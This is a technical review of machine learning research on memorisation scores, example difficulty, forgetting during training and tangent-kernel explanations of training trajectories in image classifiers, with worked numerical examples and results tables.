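Feldman and Zhang reduced this by training each network on a random 70% of the data and reusing it for every image. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet. For any given CIFAR-100 image, about 2,800 networks had it in their training data and about 1,200 did not. The estimated score is the difference between the two groups' accuracy on that image. Because each network was trained on 30% less data, the estimates probably make memorisation look somewhat more common than it is in a full training run.

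About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The memorised images therefore helped accuracy more than random ones did, even though they included outliers and mislabelled images, but the difference is small for a third of the dataset.

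Feldman and Zhang's evidence from pairs of images is stronger. They looked for pairs in which including one memorised training image raised accuracy on one test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those test images depended on a single training image. When they removed the training images in these pairs, overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly the whole loss, as the long-tail argument predicts.

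Some of the benefit is an artefact of how people collected the data. Nearly all the pairs with an influence above 0.4 were near-duplicates or photos from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of those showed similar but separate scenes.

### Cheaper substitutes

Computing the exact score is still impractical, so *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) estimates it only for the hardest 5% of each training set, assuming that the other images matter little. This presupposes that the hard examples are the memorised ones.

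Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut that cut training time by a factor of 720 but missed almost all the memorised images. They trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on the random subsets. This found 38 images with scores above 0.25, while the full method had found 18,099. The earlier layers had already memorised the images, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training made little difference.

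Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, measure something closely related, the consistency score. It is the probability that a network classifies an example correctly after training on n other examples, averaged over different values of n:

C(x, y) = Eₙ E_D Pr[f(x; D without (x, y)) = y]

D is a random training set of size n. For a fixed n, the consistency is the second term of the memorisation score. If the network fits every training label, the first term is 1, so the memorisation score is one minus the consistency at that n. The rare dog in the table has a consistency of 0.15.

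Calculating the consistency score directly for CIFAR-10 would require training more than two trillion networks. Jiang and colleagues instead trained 2,000 networks at each of several subset sizes between 10% and 90% of the data, and reused them for all the images. They also looked for substitutes that need only one training run. The best was the probability of the labeled class averaged over the epochs so far, known as confidence in dataset cartography. Its rank correlation with the consistency score peaked at about 0.9 on CIFAR-10. The correlation doesn't follow from the definitions, because the average is computed on images the network trains on, while the consistency score uses networks that have never seen the image. Counts of forgetting events did slightly worse and took more epochs to reach their best correlation.

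*Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (Zhao and Triantafillou, 2024) compared similar averages with the memorisation score itself. The Spearman correlations are all negative, because examples with high averages tend to have low memorisation scores. The table omits the minus signs.

| Average over all epochs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Needs the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the labeled class | 0.80 | 0.91 | yes |
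| Whether the prediction is correct | 0.71 | 0.89 | yes |
| Highest probability of any class | 0.76 | 0.87 | no |
| Entropy (how evenly the probabilities are spread) | 0.75 | 0.80 | no |

Computing the first of these took about 0.02% of the time needed for the CIFAR-10 memorisation scores. The label-free averages did almost as well as the others, but all of these images were in the training set. Training pushes the network towards each image's label, so the class with the highest probability usually ends up matching the label. This result therefore doesn't show that the label-free averages would work on a new input.

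Paul and colleagues reported no such correlation for EL2N, but they probably used only images with high memorisation scores, and a correlation is hard to see in such a narrow range. Their sample of 1,015 images matches the number of high-influence pairs that Feldman and Zhang found in CIFAR-100, and the images in those pairs all have high memorisation scores.

*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reports a moderate to high correlation, across 150 CIFAR-100 images, between the memorisation score and the iteration learned, which is the point after which the prediction no longer changes. The memorisation scores were crude, though, as each came from one network trained with the image and one trained without it, and could only be −1, 0 or 1.

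### Adding up the loss

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, propose adding up an example's loss over the whole of training:

CSL(i) = Σₜ ℓ(θₜ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

CSL stands for cumulative sample loss, and ℓ is the loss on the example for the network with parameters θₜ. In practice it is enough to record the loss at the end of each epoch and average these values, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) does. For the image in the eight-epoch table, the losses add up to 4.79 if its label is "dog" and 11.47 if it is "cat", which average 0.60 and 1.43 per epoch. Training computes these losses anyway, so the score takes almost no extra computation.

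Ravikumar and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions about training, the average cumulative loss of a group of examples sets an upper limit on their average memorisation score. A group with a low cumulative loss therefore can't be heavily memorised, but a group with a high loss isn't necessarily heavily memorised. The limit applies only to group averages, not to individual examples.

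In their experiments, the Pearson correlation with Feldman and Zhang's scores, which measures how close two quantities are to a straight-line relationship, was 0.79 on CIFAR-100 and 0.64 on ImageNet. The finished network's loss had a correlation of only 0.17 on CIFAR-100. By the end of training, the network has fitted nearly all the labels, so the losses are small for memorised and ordinary images alike, but the training history still shows the difference between them.

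Among the 50,000 most memorised ImageNet images, however, the correlation was only 0.21. Ravikumar and colleagues emphasise another measure, cosine similarity, which was 0.94 for the same images. But two lists of positive numbers that don't vary much have a high cosine similarity even if unrelated. Cumulative loss is good at separating memorised images from the rest, but much worse at ranking the memorised ones.

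### Mislabeled, rare or just complicated?

*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of difficult examples: those that look mislabeled, those that are easy only if the network is given the label, and those that are ambiguous either way. It tells them apart by comparing how many layers the network needs to settle on a prediction when the example is in the training set and when it isn't.

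Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, use a second round of training instead. They split the data into halves A and B, train a network on A until it gets every image right, and then continue training on B alone. The second-split forgetting time of an image in A is the second-round epoch after which the network never again predicts its label. They combine this with the image's learning time, the first-round epoch from which the network always gets it right.

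| Example in A | Learning in round one | Forgetting in round two |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | early | rarely |
| Complex, but well represented | late | rarely |
| Rare | late | slowly |
| Mislabeled | often late | quickly |

The pattern depends on which images B contains. If a bird is labeled "dog", training on the many similar, correctly labeled birds in B soon changes the prediction to "bird". B has nothing similar to the only dog of a rare breed, so that prediction changes only through gradual drift. Predictions for complex images stay right because B contains similar images with correct labels. Maini and colleagues proved versions of these results for simple linear models.

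They also tested each case separately. In a mixture of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, the network learned many of the photographs as slowly as the mislabelled images, but forgot only the mislabelled ones quickly. In a version of CIFAR-100 with subclasses of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images, learning time depended strongly on subclass size, while forgetting time hardly did. Truly ambiguous images are harder to characterise. The network learned the MNIST digits that looked ambiguous early and then forgot them quickly, but this impression comes from a few pictures.

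With 10% wrong labels, the AUROC for finding the mislabeled images was as follows.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning time | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Share of first-round epochs with a correct prediction | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Forgetting events in the first round | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting ranks combined | 0.958 | 0.926 |

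On CIFAR-100, the share of epochs with a correct prediction beat the forgetting time, and only the combination did better than both. The low values for forgetting events seem to contradict Toneva and colleagues, whose network forgot mislabeled images most often. Maini and colleagues suspect that their own networks learned these images so late that they had little time left to forget them.

Cumulative loss detects wrong labels even better than second-split forgetting does. In Ravikumar and colleagues' tests with 10% label noise, its AUROC was 0.987 on CIFAR-10 and 0.990 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.936 and 0.866 for second-split forgetting. But a high AUROC doesn't mean that cumulative loss can tell a wrong label from a rare example. If 1% of the correctly labeled images were rare and all of them scored higher than every mislabeled image, the AUROC could still be 0.99.

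Deleting images is a better test of this distinction. When Maini and colleagues deleted the images that the network had learned last, accuracy fell more than after random deletions, so many of those images were useful. When they deleted the most quickly forgotten images from noisy data, accuracy improved. When Jiang and colleagues deleted the SVHN images with the lowest consistency scores, accuracy first rose, because most of these images were mislabeled, and then fell after about 10,000 deletions, when they had begun to delete rare images.

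Feldman's argument that some useless examples look exactly like useful ones still applies to second-split forgetting. Maini and colleagues mislabeled images chosen at random, so most of the mislabeled images had many similar, correctly labeled images in B. A network would presumably forget a mislabeled image with no similar images in B as slowly as it forgets a rare one.

The method also needs a second labeled half of the data, about twice the training time, and a suitable learning rate in the second round. If the rate is too low, the network forgets nothing, and if it is too high, it forgets indiscriminately. In return, the results are more stable between runs with different seeds, with a correlation of 0.81 for forgetting time and 0.52 for learning time. Forgetting time still worked with Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, even though Adam makes networks learn easy and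 hard images at more similar speeds.

Second-split forgetting aims to separate examples that the memorisation score puts together, so we shouldn't expect it to track that score closely. Zhao and Triantafillou tested a related measure, which compares a network's probabilities before and after further training on new data. Its correlation with the memorisation score was 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and 0.62 on CIFAR-100.

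### Finding out what was in the training set

Memorisation also creates a privacy risk. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was in a network's training set. Training directly lowers the loss on the training examples, so a low loss is a sign of membership. It is a weak sign for easy examples, which have a low loss whether or not the network trained on them. But an example that the network memorises has a much lower loss when it is in the training set than when it is left out.

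The loss history adds to this evidence, because the loss drops later for memorised examples than for easy ones. According to Ravikumar and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2022) strengthened such attacks by using loss trajectories. Outsiders normally can't access a network's checkpoints, so Liu and colleagues used distilled models, networks trained to imitate another network's outputs. This takes more computation than looking at the final loss alone.

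The attack requires the record's label, as does any method that uses the loss. An attacker who already holds a patient's scan may well know the diagnosis, but a system used to diagnose a new scan does not.

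## Do inputs the network never trained on have informative trajectories?

On ordinary photographs, a held-out image's trajectory is informative, even though its predictions change only as a side effect of training on other images. Separately trained networks start to get the same test images right at about the same stage of training, and there is some evidence that predictions that settle early are more reliable. But as networks improve, they also start to misclassify some test images they previously got right, and without the label, these new errors can't be distinguished from corrections.

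### When a prediction settles

An input's iteration learned is the training step from which the network's prediction for it stays the same. Computing it requires no label, so it also works for new inputs. Baldock and colleagues set it to 0 if the prediction never changes from its value before training. "Learned" is slightly misleading, because a network can settle early on a wrong answer.

Baldock and colleagues compare this measure with the prediction depth, which describes how many layers the finished network needs to reach its prediction. At each layer, they find the 30 training images whose outputs are most similar to the new image's output. The most common label among the 30 is that layer's vote. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every vote matches the final prediction. For example, if the votes are cat, dog, cat, dog, dog and dog, starting with the raw image as layer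 0, and the final prediction is dog, the depth is 3. The votes use the labels of the training images, but not the label of the new one.

They trained three types of network (ResNet18, VGG16 and a plain network with seven hidden layers) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For each of the twelve combinations, they trained 250 networks and left out a random tenth of the training data each time, so about 25 networks never trained on any given image. In every combination, images with a greater prediction depth also had a later iteration learned on average, whether or not the network had trained on them.

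Prediction depth also indicates how much other networks will agree on an input. For each test image, Baldock and colleagues measured the depth in one ResNet18 and compared it with the predictions of 24 others, trained with different seeds. When the depth was smaller, a larger share of the 24 chose the group's most common prediction. Predictions with a small depth were also more often correct.

These experiments relate accuracy to depth, not to the iteration learned, so they don't show that predictions that settle early in training are also more often correct. That is plausible, but two positive correlations don't guarantee a third. If A and B have a correlation of 0.6, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.6 × 0.6 − (1 − 0.6²) = −0.28.

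Agreement between networks doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. For some held-out images with a small depth, nearly all the networks made the same wrong prediction. For example, they classified birds flying against a blue sky as aeroplanes. An early, stable prediction is weak evidence against this kind of error.

Baldock and colleagues picked 100 CIFAR-10 images that had a large depth when held out of training but a small depth when the network had trained on them. The full network classified only 25% of these images correctly, while the vote at layer 4, a middle layer, got 98% right. However, nobody could pick out such images in a deployed system, because this requires training on each image with its label.

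### Networks learn test images in a similar order

If a test image's trajectory depended mostly on the seed, it would describe one training run and say little about the image. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, tested this by training many networks of the same type and counting how many of them classified each image correctly after e epochs. For N networks, the share is

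TPaᵉ(x, y) = (1/N) × (number of networks that predict y for x after e epochs)

They call this the TP-agreement (TP for "true positive"). If networks of equal accuracy made independent errors, most images would have a TP-agreement close to that accuracy. With 27 networks that are each 60% accurate, the chance that all 27 get a particular image right would be 0.6²⁷, or about one in a million.

Hacohen and colleagues trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. After a few epochs, nearly all the copies got a small group of images right, and nearly all got most of the others wrong. As training went on, images moved from the second group to the first, with few in between at any time. The pattern was the same for held-out images. When copies misclassified an image, they also tended to choose the same wrong class, so even errors on new images are partly predictable.

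Networks don't need a shared training set to learn images in a similar order. Hacohen and colleagues split Fashion-MNIST into 60 parts of 1,000 images and trained 100 networks on each part. They averaged each image's TP-agreement over several training lengths to get an accessibility score, which measures how early the networks learned the image. The test images' scores were almost perfectly correlated between groups of networks trained on different parts.

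The order is also similar across types of network. On ImageNet's training images, the accessibility scores had a correlation of 0.99 between two groups of ResNet-50s, 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the older and much less accurate AlexNet. On held-out images, ResNet-50 first learned the ones that AlexNet could learn, then learned others.

This regularity depends on the data as well as the network. The shared order disappeared when Hacohen and colleagues gave images random labels, and it was also absent when the task was to separate points from two heavily overlapping random clouds. AdaBoost, which builds a classifier by adding simple rules one at a time, learned CIFAR-10 images in a rather different order, which had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order. The shared order therefore seems to come from the way neural networks pick up the structure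 of natural data, and is not simply a ranking from typical to unusual images that any learning method would follow.

### Test images that get worse

Overall accuracy normally rises during training, but accuracy on a particular image may not. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) plot the two against each other. They train the same type of network several times and use checkpoints to cover the range of overall test accuracy. An image's accuracy profile gives the share of networks at each level of overall accuracy that classify the image correctly.

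They sort images into four types. Easy images have a profile near 1 throughout, so even poor networks get them right, and hard images have a profile near 0. For "compatible" images, the accuracy on the image roughly equals the overall accuracy. The profile of a "non-monotone" image goes down somewhere as p rises. The size of the fall is

score(z) = ∫₀¹ max(0, −dA_z/dp) dp

where A_z is the profile of image z. In words, the score adds up all the falls and ignores the rises. A profile that runs 0.3, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 has a score of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Kaplun and colleagues count an image as non-monotone if its score is above 0.1, and they found many such images in ordinary test sets. Chance may account for some of them on ImageNet, where they trained ten networks of each type, because a single network that changes its answer moves the profile by 0.1.

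Compatible images rise gradually, which seems to contradict Hacohen and colleagues' finding that most images jumped from nearly always wrong to nearly always right. The sorting method may explain part of the discrepancy. Kaplun and colleagues assign each remaining image to the closest of three templates, A = 1, A = 0 and A = p. An image that jumps from 0 to 1 at p = 0.5 has a squared distance of 0.08 from A = p and 0.5 from each of the others, so it counts as compatible even though it rises suddenly.

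The falls are harder to reconcile with Hacohen and colleagues' statement that networks rarely forget an image once most of them have learned it. They looked at complete reversals, from nearly all networks right to nearly all wrong, which were very rare among training images. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 would be easy to miss on their plots, but Kaplun and colleagues would count it.

A better network can do worse on an image when the label covers only part of what the image shows. One ImageNet picture labelled "Dalmatian" shows a dog with a football. Weaker networks recognise only the dog, while stronger ones also recognise the ball and move away from the official label. On other images, stronger networks do better. They correctly classify a coffee mug with a drawing of a Dalmatian on it, which weaker networks misclassify. Corn cobs can look like honeycomb at low resolution, and networks at an intermediate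 stage seem to be good enough to reject "honeycomb" but not yet confident in "corn".

Such falls are impossible in some simple theories of learning. In one, every network has a skill s, every image has a difficulty d, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an image of difficulty 0.5, raising the skill from 1 to 1.5 raises that chance from 0.69 to 0.84. More skill raises the chance on every image, so no profile can fall. Because some profiles do fall, real test images can't all lie on a single scale of difficulty that every network shares.

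To show that the falls aren't only due to bad labels, Kaplun and colleagues built a test set called CIFAR-10-NEG. They started with the test images of CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and kept only those that CLIP, a large model pretrained on captioned pictures, classified correctly after further training on CIFAR-10. This removed most of the mislabeled and ambiguous images. They then trained several ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and chose the 100 remaining images per class with the highest non-monotonicity scores.

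As the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, their accuracy on the 1,000 images in CIFAR-10-NEG fell by about 20 percentage points. For ResNet-18, this drop is partly a result of how the images were selected, since they were chosen based on its failures. DenseNet-121 provides better evidence because it also got worse, even though it wasn't used in the selection. CIFAR-10-NEG proves that networks can get worse on some correctly labeled photographs as their overall accuracy improves, but it can't be used to estimate how common such photographs are because it is a collection of extreme cases.

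Pretraining removes most of the effect. Networks trained first on small ImageNet images and then briefly on CIFAR-10 had few non-monotone test images, and their accuracy on CIFAR-10-NEG rose along with their accuracy on CIFAR-10. Profiles were more similar between two types of network with the same pretraining than between networks of one type with and without pretraining. A test image's trajectory therefore depends a good deal on the network's pretraining.

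Noisy training labels can produce a similar reversal. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trains networks on coloured digits whose colour is a partly reliable clue to the label, and tests them on digits where the clue is weaker. With few wrong labels, networks that did better on the familiar digits also did better on the altered ones, but with many wrong labels, networks that did better on the familiar digits did worse on the altered ones. In a related comparison, stopping training before the network had fitted the noisy labels prevented the reversal.

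### Counting what the network loses

Profiles require many networks, but a similar count is possible for a single run. Stern and colleagues compare the checkpoint from epoch e with the final network, from epoch E, on a labeled test set. They define two quantities:

Fₑ = share of test images that are right at epoch e and wrong at epoch E

Lₑ = share of test images that are wrong at epoch e and right at epoch E

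Fₑ is called the forget fraction. The forgetting events of Toneva and colleagues concern training images, whereas these are images that the network has never trained on. Let Bₑ be the share that is right at both epochs. Then acc(e) = Bₑ + Fₑ and acc(E) = Bₑ + Lₑ, and subtracting one from the other gives

acc(E) = acc(e) + Lₑ − Fₑ

Here is a made-up example with 1,000 test images.

| | Right at the end | Wrong at the end | Total |
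|---|---|---|---|
| Right at epoch 60 | 620 | 80 | 700 |
| Wrong at epoch 60 | 130 | 170 | 300 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, because L₆₀ is 13% and F₆₀ is 8%. A plot of accuracy would show the rise but not the 80 lost images. In ordinary overfitting, Fₑ is larger than Lₑ at some epoch, so final accuracy is lower than accuracy at that epoch. Stern and colleagues call it "local overfitting" when losses occur even though accuracy keeps rising.

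Guessing alone can produce a positive forget fraction Fₑ. An untrained network that guesses among ten classes gets about 10% of the images right, including about 25 of the 250 that the final network in the example gets wrong, so Fₑ is already about 2.5% before the network has learned anything. Stern and colleagues therefore also checked how long the forgotten images had been classified correctly. Many of the images that the final network got wrong had been classified correctly for much of the training run, which is hard to explain by lucky guesses. An earlier version of this work, *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge* (Stern and Weinshall, 2024), also found that much of the forgetting occurred within a limited span of epochs.

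Both papers report more forgetting with less training data. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet18 trained on 10% of the images had a much higher forget fraction, Fₑ, than one trained on 90%. Part of that difference may arise because Fₑ can't exceed the final error rate, which is higher for a network trained on less data.

That explanation doesn't account for the results on network size. Stern and colleagues trained three sizes of ConvNeXt, a modern image classifier, on ImageNet. Their final accuracies were within 0.4 percentage points of each other, but the forget fraction grew with network size. The table also shows accuracy after adding earlier checkpoints with a method called Knowledge Fusion.

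| ConvNeXt size | Final network | With earlier checkpoints | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 83.21% | 83.17% | −0.04 |
| Base | 83.31% | 83.57% | +0.26 |
| Large | 82.92% | 83.96% | +1.04 |

The largest of the three networks performed slightly worse than the others on its own, but best when its checkpoints were also used. This fits the idea that it had lost more during training that was worth recovering, although three networks from one family are weak evidence.

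### Double descent

In epoch-wise double descent, the test error falls, rises and then falls again during one training run. It usually appears when many training labels are wrong, and the error rises as the network memorizes them. Stern and colleagues found that most of the test images the network began to classify correctly in the second fall were ones it had also got wrong before the rise, and that it never relearned many of the images it had lost. The gains probably come from the correctly labeled images that make up most of what the network learns late in training.

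A late change on a test image can therefore come from either a difficult general pattern or a memorised wrong label on a similar training image.

Noisy labels may not be the only cause of double descent. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) trains networks to sort simulated particle collisions into four classes. Double descent appeared with 7 million events in their natural, unequal class proportions, but not with 800,000 events split equally among the classes. The paper suggests that unequal classes change how fast the network learns different features, but the datasets also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) reviews other work that links double descent to different learning speeds. In some of that work, test error falls a second time because the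 network learns some useful features slowly, and giving the layers different learning rates reduces double descent.

### Combining old and new predictions

If earlier checkpoints know things that the final network has lost, adding them back should improve predictions on new images. Knowledge Fusion does this in the following steps:

1. Compute Fₑ for every checkpoint on labeled validation images, and pick the epoch A with the highest value.
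2. Average the probabilities from epochs A − 1, A and A + 1.
3. Mix the average with the final network's probabilities, p = ε p_A + (1 − ε) p_E, and choose the weight ε that gives the best validation accuracy.
4. Treat the mixture as the new final predictor and repeat until accuracy stops improving.

For example, suppose the final network gives an image probabilities of 0.55 for cat and 0.45 for dog, and the earlier checkpoints give 0.20 and 0.80. With ε = 0.3, the mixture is 0.445 for cat and 0.555 for dog, so the prediction changes to dog. The method needs labels only to choose the epochs and weights.

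The table compares it with the single network at its best validation epoch and with a plain average of equally spaced checkpoints. All figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Data and network | Single network | Equally spaced checkpoints | Knowledge Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 75.74 | 75.72 | 76.52 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 79.16 | 79.11 | 80.34 |
| ImageNet, MaxViT-T | 82.51 | 83.78 | 83.81 |
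| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 78.85 | 78.21 | 79.36 |
| CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels (random) | 59.03 | 66.5 | 67.43 |
| CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels (systematic) | 49.95 | 59.9 | 63.37 |

The gains are about one percentage point on ImageNet and much larger with noisy labels. Averaging several imperfect predictors often helps, whatever the reason for their errors, so a gain alone doesn't prove that the method recovered forgotten knowledge. Equally spaced checkpoints did practically as well as those chosen by forget fraction for MaxViT, but they didn't help at all for ResNet50 and ViT, which suggests that the choice of checkpoints matters for those two models.

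Ensembles of separately trained networks still perform better on clean data. One reached 82.13% on CIFAR-100, but it requires several training runs. Stern and colleagues also trained a single new network to imitate the Knowledge Fusion mixture, and it reached 80.29%, better than the mixture itself.

### Correction or loss?

Stern, Yaacoby and Weinshall (2025), in *On Local Overfitting and Forgetting in Deep Neural Networks*, study forgetting in linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. Such a network ends up computing a weighted sum of the input's features, and the sign of the sum gives the class. If the weights start at zero, the weight of feature j after n steps is approximately

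wⱼ(n) = (1 − λⱼⁿ) wⱼ*

where wⱼ* is its final value and λⱼ is a number between 0 and 1. The more a feature varies in the training data, the smaller its λⱼ and the faster the network learns its weight.

Take two features with final weights of 1 and 2, and let λ be 0.5 for the first and 0.95 for the second. For a new input with the values +1 and −1, the weighted sum after n steps is (1 − 0.5ⁿ) − 2(1 − 0.95ⁿ). This is about 0.52 after 5 steps, 0.20 after 10 and −0.02 after 14, and it approaches −1. The network predicts the positive class through step 13 and the negative class after that, because the slow feature eventually outweighs the fast one. This same trajectory is a correction if the input's true class is negative, and forgetting if it is positive.

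A late change can still be a useful warning. In the example with 1,000 images, 170 were wrong both at epoch 60 and at the end. Suppose the network changed its answer on 50 of these from one wrong class to another.

| | Images | Final network right | Checkpoint right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction at epoch 60 and at the end | 740 | 84% | 84% |
| Different predictions | 260 | 50% | 31% |

The final network's prediction is much less reliable when the checkpoint disagrees with it, and rejection scores based on disagreement rely on this kind of gap. But the final network is still right more often than the checkpoint on those inputs, so switching to the checkpoint's answer whenever they disagree would lower overall accuracy from 75% to 70%. Always knowing which of the two to trust would raise it to 83%, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is right.

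## Why might a trajectory say more than the final prediction?

Researchers have offered three explanations of why an input's trajectory might hold information that the finished network's output does not. The first is that training fits different parts of the output at different speeds. The second is that late checkpoints can be treated as a sample of the models that fit the data about equally well. The third is based on whether a new input behaves like a training example.

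### Fast and slow modes

Nobody can solve the training of a real network exactly, so Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, replace the network with a linear approximation around its starting parameters θ₀:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

Here f₀(x) is the output before training, and ∇f₀(x) lists how much the output changes with each parameter. For simplicity, the network has one output, whose sign gives the class, and the labels are +1 and −1. Training minimises the squared loss, ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

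An update that changes the output for one input also changes it for others. The size of this side effect depends on

K(x, x′) = ∇f₀(x) · ∇f₀(x′)

This function is the neural tangent kernel. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) introduced it and proved that it stays constant during training if the network is infinitely wide. Let K without arguments be the table of its values for all pairs of training examples, and let f and y be the lists of outputs and labels for the training set. Then

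df/dt = −η K (f − y)

The examples all affect one another, but the equation separates if we write the errors in terms of the eigenvectors of the table K. Each eigenvector vₖ is a pattern of error over the training set that K only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue λₖ. The error along each eigenvector shrinks independently, in proportion to exp(−ηλₖt), as *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) also derives. Training therefore removes the patterns with large eigenvalues first.

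The output for a new input x changes only through its kernel values with the training examples, k(x). Its rate of change is −η k(x) · (f − y). Adding up these changes from the start of training to time t gives

fₜ(x) = f₀(x) + Σₖ cₖ(x) [1 − exp(−ηλₖt)]

cₖ(x) = (k(x) · vₖ) (vₖ · (y − f₀)) / λₖ

Each term of the sum is a mode, and cₖ(x) is its final contribution. Computing cₖ(x) requires the training labels but not the label of x. Each mode approaches its final value at its own speed, as the fast and slow features of a linear network do. The final output depends only on the total of the contributions, while the trajectory also depends on how that total is divided between fast and slow modes.

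Suppose the learning rate is 1, the output starts at zero, and there are two modes, a fast one with eigenvalue 1 and a slow one with eigenvalue 0.01. For input B, the fast mode contributes +0.4 to the final output and the slow mode contributes −0.6. For input C, the fast mode contributes −0.2 and the slow mode contributes nothing.

| Time | Output for B | Output for C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.25 | −0.13 |
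| 10 | +0.34 | −0.20 |
| 100 | +0.02 | −0.20 |
| 200 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| 500 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Both outputs end at −0.2, so any score based only on the final output is the same for B and C. The prediction for B is positive until t = 100 ln 3, or about 110, when 0.6 × (1 − exp(−0.01t)) reaches 0.4. The prediction for C is negative throughout, so a single checkpoint from t = 10 is enough to distinguish them.

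The linear approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, but Lee and colleagues found that it closely matched networks of practical size, including a wide residual network. In many ordinary networks, however, the kernel changes as the layers learn new features, so the modes and their speeds change too.

### Why a slow contribution may be less reliable

The formula shows that the answer for B depends on a slow mode, but we need a further argument about noise to conclude that this makes the answer more likely to be wrong. Suppose every training label contains independent noise with variance σ². The eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length one, so the noise has variance σ² along each of them. If the real pattern in the labels lies mostly along the fast eigenvectors, the slow ones have a lower signal-to-noise ratio.

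Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, solve a model in which a signal emerges during training and is later lost in noise. A linear network learns from noisy examples generated by a simple "teacher" matrix. In their simulations, as in the example above, half of the directions in the input data have an eigenvalue of 1 and half have 0.01. Fitting the data multiplies the noise in the fast half of the weights (eigenvalue 1) by a factor that levels off at 1. In the slow half (eigenvalue 0.01), the factor is 0.10 at t = 1, 0.95 at t = 10 and 6.3 at t = 100, and it approaches 10.

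A weak teacher signal never stands out from the noise in the weights, while a strong one stands out from some point onwards. A signal of intermediate strength stands out for a while before the slow directions hide it again. This temporary visibility does not occur if all directions have nearly the same speed.

The slow modes may also hold details of individual training examples, according to work on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) uses inverse eigenvalues to derive one time scale for learning the general pattern and a longer one for memorising the training set. The gap between them grows with the number of training examples. According to *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025), more data shrinks the eigenvalues of the memorising modes but leaves those of the generalising modes about the same. In its experiments,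 memorisation began after the same number of steps whether each step used a small batch or the whole training set, so its onset didn't depend on how often the network revisited each example. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) finds the same split directly in the spectrum of the tangent kernel. Because diffusion models don't classify, these results can't show how often a late change makes a class prediction wrong.

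A similar separation appears in a model whose features do change. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) analyse networks with m hidden neurons, trained on noisy data in which the answer depends on one hidden direction of the input. The network learns this direction early, while its training and test errors fall together. After a training time of about m, it begins to fit the noise. Its test error then rises to that of a kernel method that doesn't use the hidden direction. Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning". Their calculation replaces the network's errors with random functions that have the same averages and correlations, but they report that it describes actual networks well.

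In this model, larger networks overfit later. This seems to conflict with larger ConvNeXts having a higher forget fraction, but Montanari and Urbani increase the amount of training data with network size, while the ConvNeXts were all trained on ImageNet.

### Simple patterns come first

In common network designs, the fast modes of the tangent kernel tend to be simple functions of the input, as *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) notes in its review of earlier work. Neural networks' preference for simple functions is called simplicity bias. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) points out that with a constant kernel, this bias comes from a fixed set of eigenvalues, and proposes a different explanation for networks whose kernel changes.

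Simplicity bias also appears in networks far from the linear approximation. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments by Kalimeris and colleagues in which a linear classifier accounted for most of what a deep network predicted early in training. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks first learn how the averages of the classes differ, then how pairs of input values vary together, and finally more complicated statistics.

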